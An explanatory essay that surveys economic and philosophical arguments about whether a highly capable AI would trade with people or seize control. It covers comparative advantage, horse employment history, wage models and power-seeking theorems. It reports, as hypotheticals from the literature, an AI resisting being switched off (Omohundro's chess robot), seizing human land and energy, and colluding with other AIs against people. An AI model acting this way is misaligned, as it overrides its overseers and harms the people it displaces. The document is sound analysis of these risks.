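# Would a highly capable AI gain from trade and cooperation, or from controlling everything itself?

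## What do the arguments claim?

A highly capable artificial intelligence (AI) could get what it needs by dealing with others, or it could try to control everything that matters and do without them. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have argued for more than two decades about which would serve it better. The simplest hopeful argument is that a clever agent would rather trade than fight, because trade makes both sides richer and fighting destroys things. On this view, any AI clever enough to be dangerous would understand this and restrain itself, so nobody would need to make it kind.

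That last point explains much of the appeal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what its final goal can be. A machine could be brilliant and have no aim except to calculate the digits of pi. If he is right, intelligence doesn't make a machine benevolent, and anyone who expects this one to act peacefully has to show that peace would help it calculate more digits.

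One family of arguments for cooperation is based on the gains from exchange. Two parties who swap their surpluses both end up better off. People who specialise get better at their work, war destroys things that either side could have used, and parties who trust each other spend less on guards and lawyers. The economist Hanson (1999), in *Dreams of Autarky*, emphasises specialisation. He writes that until a few centuries ago, most people lived in small groups that supplied nearly all their own needs. Then towns, regions and finally countries specialised, and the gains were large enough to pay for moving parts and materials around the world. He grants that self-sufficiency ("autarky") is physically possible, but claims that it costs more than it yields and that this will stay true of future factories and software. He also expected software to become collectively much smarter than people long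 before anyone built a single program that could pass for human in conversation. That forecast now looks wrong, although the companies that build such programs depend on a worldwide chain of chip makers and power suppliers, which is roughly what he would have predicted.

A talk summary on AI researcher Steve Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems (2009), describes one way conflict wastes resources. Each of two opponents makes its own structure and behaviour so complicated that the other must spend resources on sensing and modelling it. Omohundro calls this "Mutually Assured Distraction". Posing a hard problem is easier than solving one (on a standard but unproven assumption in computer science), so he thinks some range of weaker entities could live alongside stronger ones, though humans might not fall within that range.

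The other family of arguments concerns the search for better designs, theories and plans. Many independent searchers try different things and catch one another's mistakes, so an AI that absorbed or silenced everyone else would lose discoveries it could not have made alone. Hanson gave a historical version in an online debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team built a working hypertext system and showed the public the first computer mouse in 1968. Engelbart wanted his team to keep using its tools to build better ones. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

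Refuting one family of arguments does not refute the other. An AI might benefit from human ideas even if it had nothing to gain from human goods. If it needed no outside ideas, it might still lose too much in a war for fighting to be worthwhile.

Hanson argued against self-sufficient futures in 1999, and Bostrom introduced the idea of a "singleton", a single decision-maker with no rival, in remarks published in 2002. Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any powerful AI would try to acquire resources. Late that year, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether one AI could improve itself so fast that it would leave everyone else behind. Hanson held that most conflicts in modern societies take place within "systems of peace and property", where the winners seldom do others much harm by spending their gains. Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps in technology, where one project makes a discovery that gives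 it the option of taking over, even if everyone had shared their progress until that day. He also complained that Hanson filled his analyses with "little black boxes assumed to be similar to humans", a remark Hanson quotes in *Are AIs Homo Economicus?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. As late as 2022, *The Future Economics of Artificial Intelligence* included the singleton among the topics that economists had neglected.

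### The terms

An *optimiser* is a system that chooses actions to achieve a goal as fully as it can. A simple example is a route planner that compares the available roads and picks the quickest.

Suppose a seller would sell a bicycle for anything above £50 and a buyer would pay up to £80. The £30 difference is their *gains from trade*, the extra value two parties get by exchanging rather than each working alone. The price determines only how they divide it. If they fail to agree, the seller keeps the bicycle and the buyer keeps the money. This outcome is their *disagreement point*, which is what each party ends up with if they reach no agreement, including any harm the other side can do. If the buyer might then steal the bicycle, the seller's disagreement point is much worse, even though the bicycle's value hasn't changed.

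*Leverage* is whatever makes the other side worse off if it refuses. It can come from supplying something the other side needs, as the only plumber in a village does when a pipe bursts. It can also come from being able to do harm, as the man with the bolt cutters can.

An *insatiable goal* is one for which more resources always have substantial value. A collector who wants as many stamps as possible has such a goal, but a person who wants a warm house does not, because they stop buying fuel once the house is warm.

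A *singleton* is a single decision-maker, at the highest level, that controls everything important and has no rival. A parent who makes every rule in a household comes close, but courts and police have authority over the parent. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) says a singleton can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. A singleton may also contain many different people and groups who pursue their own ends. This matters for the search argument, because a world with one ruler could still have many searchers.

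Bostrom and Yudkowsky both see some advantage in the right sort of singleton, because a single ruler would end the waste of conflict. Advocates of trade also cite this waste as a reason to avoid conflict. Bostrom notes that arms races are costly even when no war follows, and Yudkowsky argues that where many entities can attack one another, all of them spend heavily on defence and deterrence. But Bostrom also worries that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it, whereas when one state goes bad, its neighbours may overtake it or its people may leave.

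### Why resources help with almost any goal

The case for expecting trouble starts with a machine that looks harmless. In *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. More space, time, matter and energy would let it play more and better chess, so it also has a reason to acquire them, and its goal gives it no reason to care who suffers in the process.

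Bostrom argues that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because these raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He calls this general claim the instrumental convergence thesis. Omohundro calls such aims "drives", a word Bostrom dislikes because it suggests an inner urge. Bostrom points out that most people file a tax return without having a drive to do so.

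Bostrom argues that an agent with mature technology could use matter and energy for almost any purpose, including more computing, backup copies and defences. Even an agent that cared only about one small region of space could use distant resources to protect that region or to work out better plans for it. His most extreme example is an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to keep recounting them. Each recount helps less than the one before, but the agent continues if using resources has no downside and no other action would help more. The example gives only limited support for expecting conquest, because a small downside or risk would be enough to stop this agent, while an agent with an insatiable goal would continue.

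This argument depends on premises that can be false. The agent's goal has to extend some way into the future, and resources have to help achieve it. The agent also has to gain more from acquiring resources than it uses up in the process, and Bostrom allows that expansion may not be worthwhile for an agent that has no easy way to do it. He makes a similar allowance for agents that face rivals of similar power, where he says nobody yet fully understands the strategic considerations. Finally, the designers must not have built in anything that counteracts the tendency to acquire resources. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, describes tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted".

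The theory also assumes that the system has options beyond its official task. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018) criticizes the chess robot example on this ground. An ordinary chess program searches only among chess moves, so it would not find a tactic such as robbery unless someone had given it actions outside the game. This seems right about chess programs, but the objection is weaker for software agents that companies connect to web browsers, code and payment systems, since those agents do have wider options. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, the mathematician Häggström (2018) examines other possible weak points in the theory, including moral realism (the view that there are objective moral facts) and human motivation. Humans do fit the theory poorly, since many people could get richer but don't try to.

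Even if all the premises are true, it follows only that the agent has a reason to get resources, and trade is one way to get them. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) lists trade with manipulation, theft, domination and murder as means of obtaining what others hold.

### Trade compared with what?

Whether trade is the best item on that list depends on the alternative, and discussions often confuse three comparisons. Some made-up figures illustrate how they differ.

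Suppose an AI working alone produces 100 units of whatever it values. If people do work worth 25 units to it and it pays them 15, its total rises to 110, so it does better by trading than by working alone. Economics textbooks make the same comparison when they use Ricardo's principle to show that trade can be beneficial even when one party is better at everything.

Instead of trading, the AI could seize the people's land, power stations and computers. These would yield it another 60 units, but it would lose 20 to fighting and damage. It would end up with 140 units, even without the people's work. The textbook result does not apply to this choice, because it assumes that each side keeps its property whatever happens.

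An AI may also gain more by replacing its trading partners than by trading with them. If it can build machines that do the people's work for 5 units instead of 15, it ends with 120 without attacking anyone. A manufacturer that starts making its own screws steals nothing, but its screw supplier still goes out of business. Replacement also removes a drawback of seizing people's property. An AI that seized the property and ran the machines would have 160.

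The results depend on the figures chosen. If the fighting cost 60 instead of 20, and no machine could do the people's work for less than 15, trade would win all three comparisons. But the example does show that winning the first comparison, as trade very often does, doesn't determine the results of the other two.

In 2008, Yudkowsky explicitly compared an AI's payoffs from trading and from taking. He imagined an AI whose goals give no weight to human welfare and which has just won a decisive first-mover advantage. He put its payoff from sharing technology and trading at 10, and its payoff from taking over the universe at 1,000. He stipulated both the numbers and the decisive advantage, so the comparison illustrates what follows from such a lead but is not evidence that any AI will have one. Hanson granted that an AI that saw itself in a total war would fight, but replied that Yudkowsky still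 had to argue that AI was more winner-take-all than every earlier technology. Hanson found it hardest to believe that an AI would go from well below human ability to well above it in less than a week, before rival teams could react. The two disagreed less about what a dominant AI with alien goals would do than about whether there would be one.

### Trade with whom?

Most people picture humans as the AI's partner. Humans begin with nearly all the property and much of the useful knowledge, which gives them leverage. But they are slower than software, they need food and land that an AI could put to other uses, and they cannot let others inspect their minds.

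Other AIs of similar power are a different case, because they can fight back and may be able to trust one another easily. Bostrom suggests that an agent could make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify that it had done so. People have to rely on rougher methods. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a driver who wants to cross several busy lanes. Another driver will make room only if the first can commit to moving along and not staying in the gap, so without a believable promise both miss out. But Dafoe and colleagues also warn that skill at cooperating can be used to exclude or coerce third parties. For example, two AIs that deal honestly with each other might agree to divide what belongs to humans.

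The argument that an AI would gain from trading with humans most easily overlooks the AI's own copies as trading partners. Software can duplicate itself, and copies with the same goal would not disagree about what to aim for. If a million copies each specialised in a different job, they might gain much of the division of labour that Hanson credits with making people rich, without any outsiders. How loyal the copies would stay and how differently they would think are open questions, but the benefits of specialisation protect humans only if the specialists have to be human.

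### What it means to constrain an AI

The arguments about exchange and search identify a *constraint* on an AI if, for the reasons they give, the AI achieves its own goal better by leaving others with resources and choices. An AI that spares people because it is fond of them may be very welcome, but trade has not constrained it. Peace is not enough either, because people who surrender everything at the first threat also have peace. Resources alone are not enough, because a well-run zoo gives its animals food and shelter but few choices.

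An AI that cooperates only because cooperation serves its goal will do so only while that remains true. Bostrom's pi-calculating machine would cooperate as long as it expected cooperation to yield more digits of pi. If it came to expect more digits from destroying the human species, he writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn", even though its goal had not changed.

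## Does comparative advantage make weaker agents worth keeping?

In 1817, the economist David Ricardo gave the standard argument for trade between unequal partners. In his example, England needs 100 people working for a year to make one lot of cloth and 120 to make one lot of wine. Portugal needs only 90 for the cloth and 80 for the wine, but it still gains from trading with England. If England makes two lots of cloth, Portugal makes two lots of wine, and they swap one lot for one, each country ends up with one lot of both. That is the same as if it had made both itself, but England has saved a year's work by 20 people and Portugal a year's work by 10.

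Portugal gains by making wine and trading it for cloth. For each lot of cloth it makes, it gives up 1.13 lots of wine, while England gives up only 0.83. England therefore has a *comparative advantage* in cloth, which means it gives up less of other goods to make cloth than its partner does. Someone who is worse at every job still has a comparative advantage in one of them, unless both parties face exactly the same trade-offs between jobs. If this carried over to AI, people would remain worth trading with however good the machines became.

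### Hamburgers and cat videos

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong tests the idea on an extreme case in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*. A human and an AI can each make two things, at these costs in energy:

| | One hamburger | One cat video | Hamburgers given up per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10,000 joules | 10,000 joules | 1 |
| AI | 5 joules | 20 joules | 4 |

As Ricardo's principle predicts, both sides gain at any price between one and four hamburgers per video. At Armstrong's price of two, the human spends 10,000 joules making a video and gets two hamburgers that would have taken 20,000 joules to make, saving 10,000. The AI spends 10 joules making the hamburgers and gets a video that would have taken it 20, saving 10.

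But the human used 10,000 joules to make one video, and the AI could have made 500 with the same energy. The AI saves 10 joules by trading and would gain 10,000 by taking the human's energy.

Armstrong adds that if the human could make 100 videos a day, and history lasted only that day, the AI would try to seize the energy even with a one in 50,000 chance of success. That figure seems too low if a failed attempt would end the trade. A day's trading saves the AI enough energy for 50 videos, and a day's stolen energy would be enough for 50,000, so the AI would need a better than one in 1,000 chance, which is still very small.

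Armstrong gives three reasons why countries mostly trade with each other instead of conquering each other. Hardly any country is better than another at everything, let alone thousands of times better. Most of a conquered country's value lies in its people and infrastructure, which the invader has to win over or rebuild. War also damages the invader.

### What the theorem leaves out

Ricardo's result holds only while each side keeps its property. Yudkowsky's example of what can happen otherwise is the European arrival in the Americas, where the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land they lived on. (When theft pays better than trade is a question for models of theft and taxation.)

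Ricardo also assumed that neither country could use the other's inputs. Portuguese winemakers could not use English labour, so England's workers either made something in England or made nothing. Energy is different, because the same joules can run a person or a computer. This matters even if nobody steals anything. In Armstrong's example, the human can earn at most four hamburgers by turning 10,000 joules into a video. The AI could offer ten hamburgers for the energy instead. It would use 50 joules to make them and gain 9,950 joules overall. The human would be wise to accept, and would then live off selling energy instead of making videos. A human who owned no energy and had to buy it in the same market could not afford to make videos at all.

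Transaction costs have to be small too. The AI saves only 10 joules per video, so if it uses more than that to explain what it wants, agree on a price and check the result, it should make the video itself. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, raises this problem in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*. He expects an AI to finish many jobs in less time than it would take to describe them to a person. He also expects people to do worse work with the same materials, which would make hiring them expensive even at a low wage.

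Finally, the theorem assumes that both parties go on existing. Suppose a man can grow 800 calories of food a day on his own and can get 1,200 by trading. Trade gives him half as much food again, but he will still starve. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky complains that the arithmetic assumes "everyone's labor just ontologically goes on existing". Comparative advantage guarantees that a worker's labor has a positive price, provided it is useful and costs little to arrange, but not that the price covers the worker's upkeep.

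### Horses after the tractor

Horses are the best-known example of workers whose upkeep came to exceed their value. The essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history* compares a horse that can plough one acre or haul 5 ton-miles in a day (one ton-mile is a ton moved one mile) with a tractor that can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing, because it gives up 5 ton-miles of hauling for each acre it ploughs, while the tractor gives up 10. A farmer with one of each and three acres to plough should have the horse plough one acre, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles.

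If hauling earns 10 cents a ton-mile, the horse is worth a dollar a day to the farmer. It has a comparative advantage in ploughing whether its upkeep is 80 cents a day or $1.20, but he should keep it only if its upkeep is 80 cents.

The history of working horses fits this argument. The economist Brian Albrecht, in *You are not a horse* (2026), puts the American horse population at 4.3 million in 1840 and 27.3 million in 1920. By 1960, farms had only about 3 million horses and mules. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in a passage accompanying The Geography of Transport Systems' *Horse-Drawn Carriage, Dublin c1900*, writes that England had 3.25 million working horses in 1901 and fewer than two million by 1924. He adds that there was always a wage at which all these horses could have stayed in work, but it "did not pay for their feed".

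Until about 1900, though, people who predicted that horses would no longer be needed were wrong. Railways cut the number of coaches running between Liverpool and Manchester from twenty-nine a day in early 1830 to one by 1833. But trains also brought in more goods and passengers, and horses carried them to and from the stations. The number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. Machines that did some of the horses' work raised demand for the rest of it, and demand for horses collapsed only when an engine could do nearly all of their work.

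Farms replaced horses even though feed became cheaper. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, partly because there were fewer horses to eat it. The author's reply to a reader of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* suggests that other costs mattered more, such as stabling, vets and the farmer's own time. The land that grew the feed also had other uses. One British farmer calculated that a horse ate the product of five acres. According to the transport magazine *Access* (2007), that land could have fed six to eight people.

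When tractors replaced farm horses, fewer of the animals were slaughtered than the usual phrase about the glue factory suggests. In 1940, 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from American farms, and federally inspected plants slaughtered only 19,000 of them. Many farmers kept their old animals after buying a tractor and bred fewer new ones, which was gentler than slaughter, but most of the horses still disappeared.

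### How low could wages go?

People are not horses, but the same gap between a positive wage and a living one could open up for them. Matthew Barnett sets out the mechanism in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means technology that can replace human workers in every task. Barnett starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

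Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ, where a + b + c = 1

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and W is land or anything else that nobody can make more of. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is a · A · Lᵃ⁻¹ · Kᵇ · Wᶜ.

Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, and that AI multiplies the supply of labour by 100. If nothing else changes, wages fall by 84 per cent. If capital also grows a hundredfold, they fall by 37 per cent, because land has not grown. Better technology could make up for this, and in the second case a rise of about 60 per cent in A would be enough. Barnett thinks technology may well keep pace for many years but not for ever, since there must be physical limits to how productive anything can become. Land and energy would then grow scarcer relative to the number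 of workers.

If all workers are human, starvation eventually stops wages from falling further by shrinking the supply of labour. AI removes this limit if machines can do the same work on less energy than a person needs, because their numbers can keep growing after wages have dropped below what a person can live on. Barnett guesses that there is a 1 in 3 chance of wages falling that low within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These odds don't come from the model, which mainly shows that Ricardo's principle doesn't rule such wages out.

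### The optimists' best case

Most people who invoke comparative advantage know that it has limits. In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2024) describes a venture capitalist who hires a secretary who types more slowly than he does, because typing would take time away from his deals. Smith argues that AI faces a similar tradeoff. Computing power is always finite, so using it for one task leaves less for others, and human brains and muscles don't use any.

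Smith's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, reposted in 2026 with some clarifications, uses medicine as its main example. A certain amount of computing power can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor or $2,000 as an electrical engineer, while a human doctor produces $200. The AI produces five times as much value as the human doctor, but using it for medicine means giving up $2,000 of engineering. It is therefore better for the AI to do the engineering and the human to see the patient. Smith thinks this argument holds even if AI becomes more abundant, because a richer society would find more valuable things for AI to do, so the cost of diverting it to ordinary jobs would keep rising.

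Smith admits one large exception, which arises because people and AI both need energy. If the owners of AI could turn more energy directly into more computing, they might bid up its price until others could not afford fuel or food. He doubts it would go that far, because chip factories are also a bottleneck (their cost doubles about every four years) and because governments would step in. In the repost he favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much land and energy. Newman replies that this moves the argument from economics to politics. That seems right, and it matters more when the AI itself is choosing. Smith assumes that people own the AI, and a government can tax those owners only while it is stronger than they are.

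*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) gives reason to doubt Smith's claim about rising costs as well. In its model, either people or computing power can do any job, and computing power grows without limit. Nobody will pay a worker more than the value of the computing power that would replace them. If an hour of bookkeeping takes computing power that could otherwise produce $8 of goods, a bookkeeper earns at most $8 an hour. In the basic model, this ceiling does not keep rising. Once computers can do every job that growth depends on, each further unit of computing power adds the same amount to output, so its price levels off.

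Ricardo's specialisation breaks down in Restrepo's model because if only people did some essential job, the supply of that work would stay fixed and limit the growth of the whole economy. So computers end up doing all the essential work, sometimes alongside people. Restrepo still finds that wages are positive and on average higher than before AGI, which is much better than Barnett's forecast. But labour's share of income falls towards zero, and the model takes the number of workers as given and leaves out the cost of keeping them alive.

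Maxwell Tabarrok offers a different defence in *What about the horses*. He says engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, meaning they were better by about the same factor at every task. AI, by contrast, might be worth 1,000 programmers but only two economists, and both sides can specialise where the ratios differ. Even university graduates and other workers are far from perfect substitutes for each other. He adds that people, unlike horses, can use new technology and capital, as a farmer does when driving a tractor. He also argues that people own the AIs and will spend some of the proceeds on other people's work.

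Replies below the essay dispute the claim that imperfect substitution leads to good wages. Engines were not perfect substitutes for horses either, since horses could reproduce, heal and find their own way home, but buyers choose whichever option does the job more cheaply. Another reply describes the roughly 100 watts a human body uses as a "biologically-imposed minimum wage". If an AI that is better at everything runs on 10 watts, the energy for one person could run ten AIs. The Ricardian model also assumes a fixed number of workers on each side, but anyone with the hardware can start another AI in minutes, while raising a new human worker takes about 20 years. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that the optimists assume most workers have judgement or knowledge that AI will need, when that is true of only some jobs.

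Tabarrok's point about spending is harder to dismiss, and Albrecht develops it. If AI took over 85 per cent of the economy, and people spent the remaining 15 per cent on things with at least 30 per cent human labour, such as elder care or live music, workers would still receive at least 4.5 per cent of all income, which could be plenty in a very rich economy. In experiments Albrecht cites, exclusivity raised the value of human-made art by 44 per cent and of AI-made art by only 21 per cent.

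But these are the preferences of human customers. An AI that wanted only digits of pi would pay nothing extra for a hand-thrown pot. Human taste can keep people in work as long as people have money, and if wages collapse, that money has to come from property. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to wreck wages but leave most people better off, because they also earn income from investments. That forecast may be sound if the law protects shareholders, but it gives an AI no reason to respect their shares.

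### A little sunlight

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky argues that an AI with the whole solar system to use would not leave the Earth alone, though some optimists hope it would. If the AI surrounded the Sun with collectors, leaving a gap for the Earth would lose it only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault, who then had $170 billion, for $77. That is about the same fraction of Arnault's fortune, but he doesn't give $77 to everyone who asks.

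Yudkowsky compares trying to buy the sunlight to trying to get $77 from Arnault by selling him a biscuit. Arnault might value a biscuit at more than $77, but he can buy one elsewhere for much less. To keep the sunlight through trade, people would have to use it to make something the AI valued more than whatever it could make with the same light. This looks unlikely, because crops store roughly 1 per cent of the sunlight that falls on them and people use most of the food to stay alive, while ordinary solar panels turn about 20 per cent of the sunlight into electricity.

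The argument assumes that the AI has an insatiable goal, that nobody can stop it, and that it is wholly indifferent to people. Keeping humans alive would take so few of its resources that even a slight fondness for them would be enough reason to do it, though that would be kindness rather than trade. Yudkowsky himself calculates that 800 gigawatts, a small part of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, would keep everyone's body running.

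### Why people don't trade with ants

Katja Grace (2023), who founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks pessimists about AI misunderstand ants when they say, as they often do, that an AI would no more trade with us than we trade with ants. Ants could do useful work for us, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, driving other insects off crops, looking for smoke inside walls or carrying glue into cracks. We can't get this work by force, because all we could take from an ant is a little dirt and some crumbs.

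The ants would also be cheap to hire. A million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or $3 worth of sugar, so Grace supposes $5 a day would hire them. Meat ants can strip perhaps 70 grams a day from a small carcass, and she guesses a small cafeteria drops about 50 grams of crumbs. The ants could therefore keep its floor clean for $5 a day, while a human cleaner charges around $35 an hour.

Grace concludes that we don't trade with ants because we can't talk to them. We can't tell them what we want or that we would give them something in return, and they may not be able to remember a bargain for five minutes. An AI could talk to us. Even a message as simple as "go over there and we won't kill you" would be enough for a deal that left both sides better off.

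Grace is persuasive about ants, but ants have an advantage over us that people may not keep over AI. Ants can do things that we can't, and we don't know how to build an ant-sized machine that does them as well. Grace accepts that AI systems will probably do everything humans do eventually, though perhaps not as soon as they become powerful, and she expects people to have niche uses for a while. The cafeteria job is an example of a niche that a machine can take over. A $300 robot vacuum cleaner that lasts three years costs about 27 cents a day plus electricity. Even if ants understood every word we said, they would lose that job at $5 a day, though they might keep the pipe work until somebody built a good pipe robot.

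The same calculation applies to people. Suppose a machine costs $1 million to design and $10 per job, while a person costs $50 per job. The machine becomes cheaper after 25,000 jobs. People would keep the rare and awkward tasks that nobody would bother to design a machine for. But a general-purpose robot spreads its design cost over thousands of tasks, including the rare ones, and an AI that is good at engineering would also lower that cost. Adults have a further advantage because the cost of raising them has already been paid. This may protect them better than it protects their children, much as farmers kept old horses but bred few new ones.

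Some jobs require a human being, so they would remain even if an AI could build a machine for everything else. Horses, similarly, still race and give rides, though machines have replaced them in most other work. An AI that wanted to study human behaviour would need some humans, but a few thousand might be enough.

An AI could also pay people to stay out of its way. Grace includes leaving our houses in her list of useful things ants could do, and she would gladly put out a plate of honey in exchange. But that would be paying ants to stop being a nuisance, and people would use poison instead if it were cheaper. The most an AI would pay people not to resist it is similarly limited, and depends on how much damage they could do rather than how well they work.

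## When would a stronger agent trade rather than take?

Ricardo's principle assumes that each side keeps its property. *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 2007) models an economy without property. Its agents want various goods and know who is stronger than whom. A stronger agent can take anything a weaker one has and loses nothing by doing so, but each agent can consume only a limited amount.

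The strongest agent takes the goods it likes best, the next strongest takes its favourites from what remains, and so on down to the weakest. The taking then stops because no agent wants anything that a weaker one holds. Piccione and Rubinstein show that, under standard textbook assumptions, this outcome is *efficient*, meaning that no other division of the goods would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

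Suppose Ann is stronger than Ben, Ben is stronger than Cal, and all three rank a lake house above a town house and a town house above a farmhouse. Ann takes the lake house, Ben takes the town house and Cal gets the farmhouse. Cal would like to swap, but neither of the others would agree. A market could produce the same result if a chief who wanted only gold owned and sold the houses, and Ann had the most gold and Cal the least.

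The efficiency of trade is not enough to show that a clever AI would choose it, because taking everything can be efficient too. If the AI had a use for everything it took, giving any of it back would make the AI worse off.

Weaker agents do better in the jungle if the strongest agent has unusual tastes. If Ann liked the farmhouse best, Ben and Cal would get the houses they prefer. Weaker agents also do better if the strongest is easy to satisfy. Piccione and Rubinstein admit that without a limit on consumption the strongest agent would get everything, but they defend the limit by arguing that people can physically consume only so much. That defence doesn't apply to an AI with an insatiable goal, and it applies only partly to human rulers. Olson (1993) points out in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* that autocrats are expensive mainly because they want armies, prestige and more territory,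 and much less because of their palaces and shoes.

The efficiency result also depends heavily on its assumptions. Houba, Luttens and Weikard (2017) find in *Pareto efficiency in the jungle* that slightly weaker assumptions about tastes and consumption allow outcomes other than agents picking in order of strength. Piccione and Rubinstein themselves discuss a further problem, which production causes. Suppose the strong agent can keep warm by burning either coal or timber and doesn't care which, while the weak agent needs the timber for a roof. If the strong agent happens to burn the timber, the weak one loses its roof and the strong one is no better off than if it had burned coal. An AI indifferent to people could do a lot of this kind of damage.

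### When would an AI leave people's land alone?

An AI with unusual goals might still want ordinary resources to achieve them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned this idea into a set of theorems. Their model divides the universe into regions, and the agent's actions in each region may use up or produce resources. The agent scores the final state of every region and chooses the plan with the highest total score.

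Suppose people live in a region whose state doesn't affect the agent's score, but the agent can do something there that returns at least the resources it uses, as a solar panel eventually returns the energy used to build it. If the resources it gains would let it achieve a higher score elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal plan interferes with the people's region. This can be true even if the agent cares a little about the region. For example, if the region's state can affect the agent's score by at most 10 points, and the region's resources would add 11 points elsewhere, the agent still interferes.

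Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy world, the Bit Universe, in which each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the digit into an X. It can also use one unit of energy to flip a digit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible and gives some regions more weight than others. If it gives no weight to the region where people live, it burns all or nearly all of that region to make 1s elsewhere, as long as there are enough 0s elsewhere to change.

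If the agent does care about the people's region, it rearranges that region. Suppose the region is the whole world and reads 0101, which is how the people want it, but the agent prefers 1s. The agent burns one 0 and uses the energy to change the other to a 1. This leaves X111, which is better for the agent but worse for the people.

In this model, an agent leaves a region alone only if exploiting it would use more resources than it yielded, or if the agent values the region as it is. An agent that could find more energy elsewhere would still have reason to exploit the region, because it could take both. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that exploiting the Earth would use too many resources to be worthwhile. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and living matter stores about another 100 million joules on the average square metre. They expect such an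 agent to trade with people only while trade brings in more than force does. They accept that trade might well be the easiest way for a machine to get resources if it were not much more powerful than all of humanity together.

The theorems describe an agent that finds the best of all possible plans, which no real system can do. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* criticizes them along with other attempts to prove that AI will seek power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the claim that power helps with many goals. But he thinks the claim may not predict much, because it is not always possible to say which of an agent's options would give it more power.

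The theorems don't cover how much a region yields with its people still working in it, which is the larger gap for the question of trade. If people produce more for the AI when it leaves them something, taking everything may not be its best plan.

### The bandit who settles down

Olson's theory of dictatorship began with a puzzle about China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country. The warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed the people in his territory heavily, but he also suppressed bandits and defeated the large army of a bandit called White Wolf. Most of the people apparently much preferred Feng to the bandits, even though he robbed them continuously and the bandits soon moved on.

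Olson argues that a roving bandit has no reason to leave anything behind, because he won't be there to benefit from it. People who expect such visits produce little, so there is soon little to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can do better by taking only part of what people make, because they then have a reason to make more and he will be there to tax it.

Suppose people produce 110 units a year if the ruler taxes them at 20 per cent, 100 units at 40 per cent and 60 units at 60 per cent. He collects 22, 40 and 36 units, so a selfish ruler choosing among these three rates picks 40 per cent. Because he then receives 40 per cent of everything his subjects make, he also gains from spending on roads for them, until one more unit of spending adds only 2.5 units to their output. Olson calls this stake in the whole society's output an "encompassing interest". He compares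 such a ruler to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle, rather than to a wolf.

Olson's ruler seizes any asset worth more than the tax he expects to collect on it while in power. If a mill is worth 1,000 and yields 80 a year in tax, a ruler who expects five more years in power would collect only 400, so he takes the mill. A ruler who expects to last for decades would collect more by leaving it with the miller. Olson therefore thinks subjects have good reason to mean it when they say "long live the king".

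Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson assumes a ruler who behaves like a profit-maximiser, which Stalin and Mao did not, even though they stayed in one place. An AI might fit the theory better because it might pursue its goal more consistently. But the theory also applies only if people's output is a good means to that goal.

### Punishment and flight

In a 2025 paper, revised in June 2026, the economist Henry Thompson applied Olson's reasoning to AI. He grants the pessimists' assumptions that the AI wants resources, cares nothing for people and may be far stronger than any government. People in his model produce zinc, which stands for anything the AI might want from them. He considers four situations, each with less protection for people than the one before.

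In the first case, people can punish the AI. The AI chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and if it steals, people choose whether to punish it. They will do so only if letting the theft go would hurt them more than punishing it. If the theft does them 50 units of harm and punishing it would do them 20, the threat is believable. The AI expects to be worse off if it is punished than if it pays, so it pays.

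If the theft does only 10 units of harm, people let it go. Thompson accepts this, since societies also tolerate some crime when perfect enforcement would be too expensive. But his calculation covers only one round. An AI that stole 10 units every week would eventually take far more than 50, and people would need to commit to punishing small thefts even at a loss.

In the second situation, the AI is too strong to punish, but other AIs of equal strength control neighbouring areas. If the local AI takes everything, people can move part of their zinc production to a rival's area and never come back. The local AI may do better to "skim", taking little enough that they stay. The AIs would then compete for people by taking less from them.

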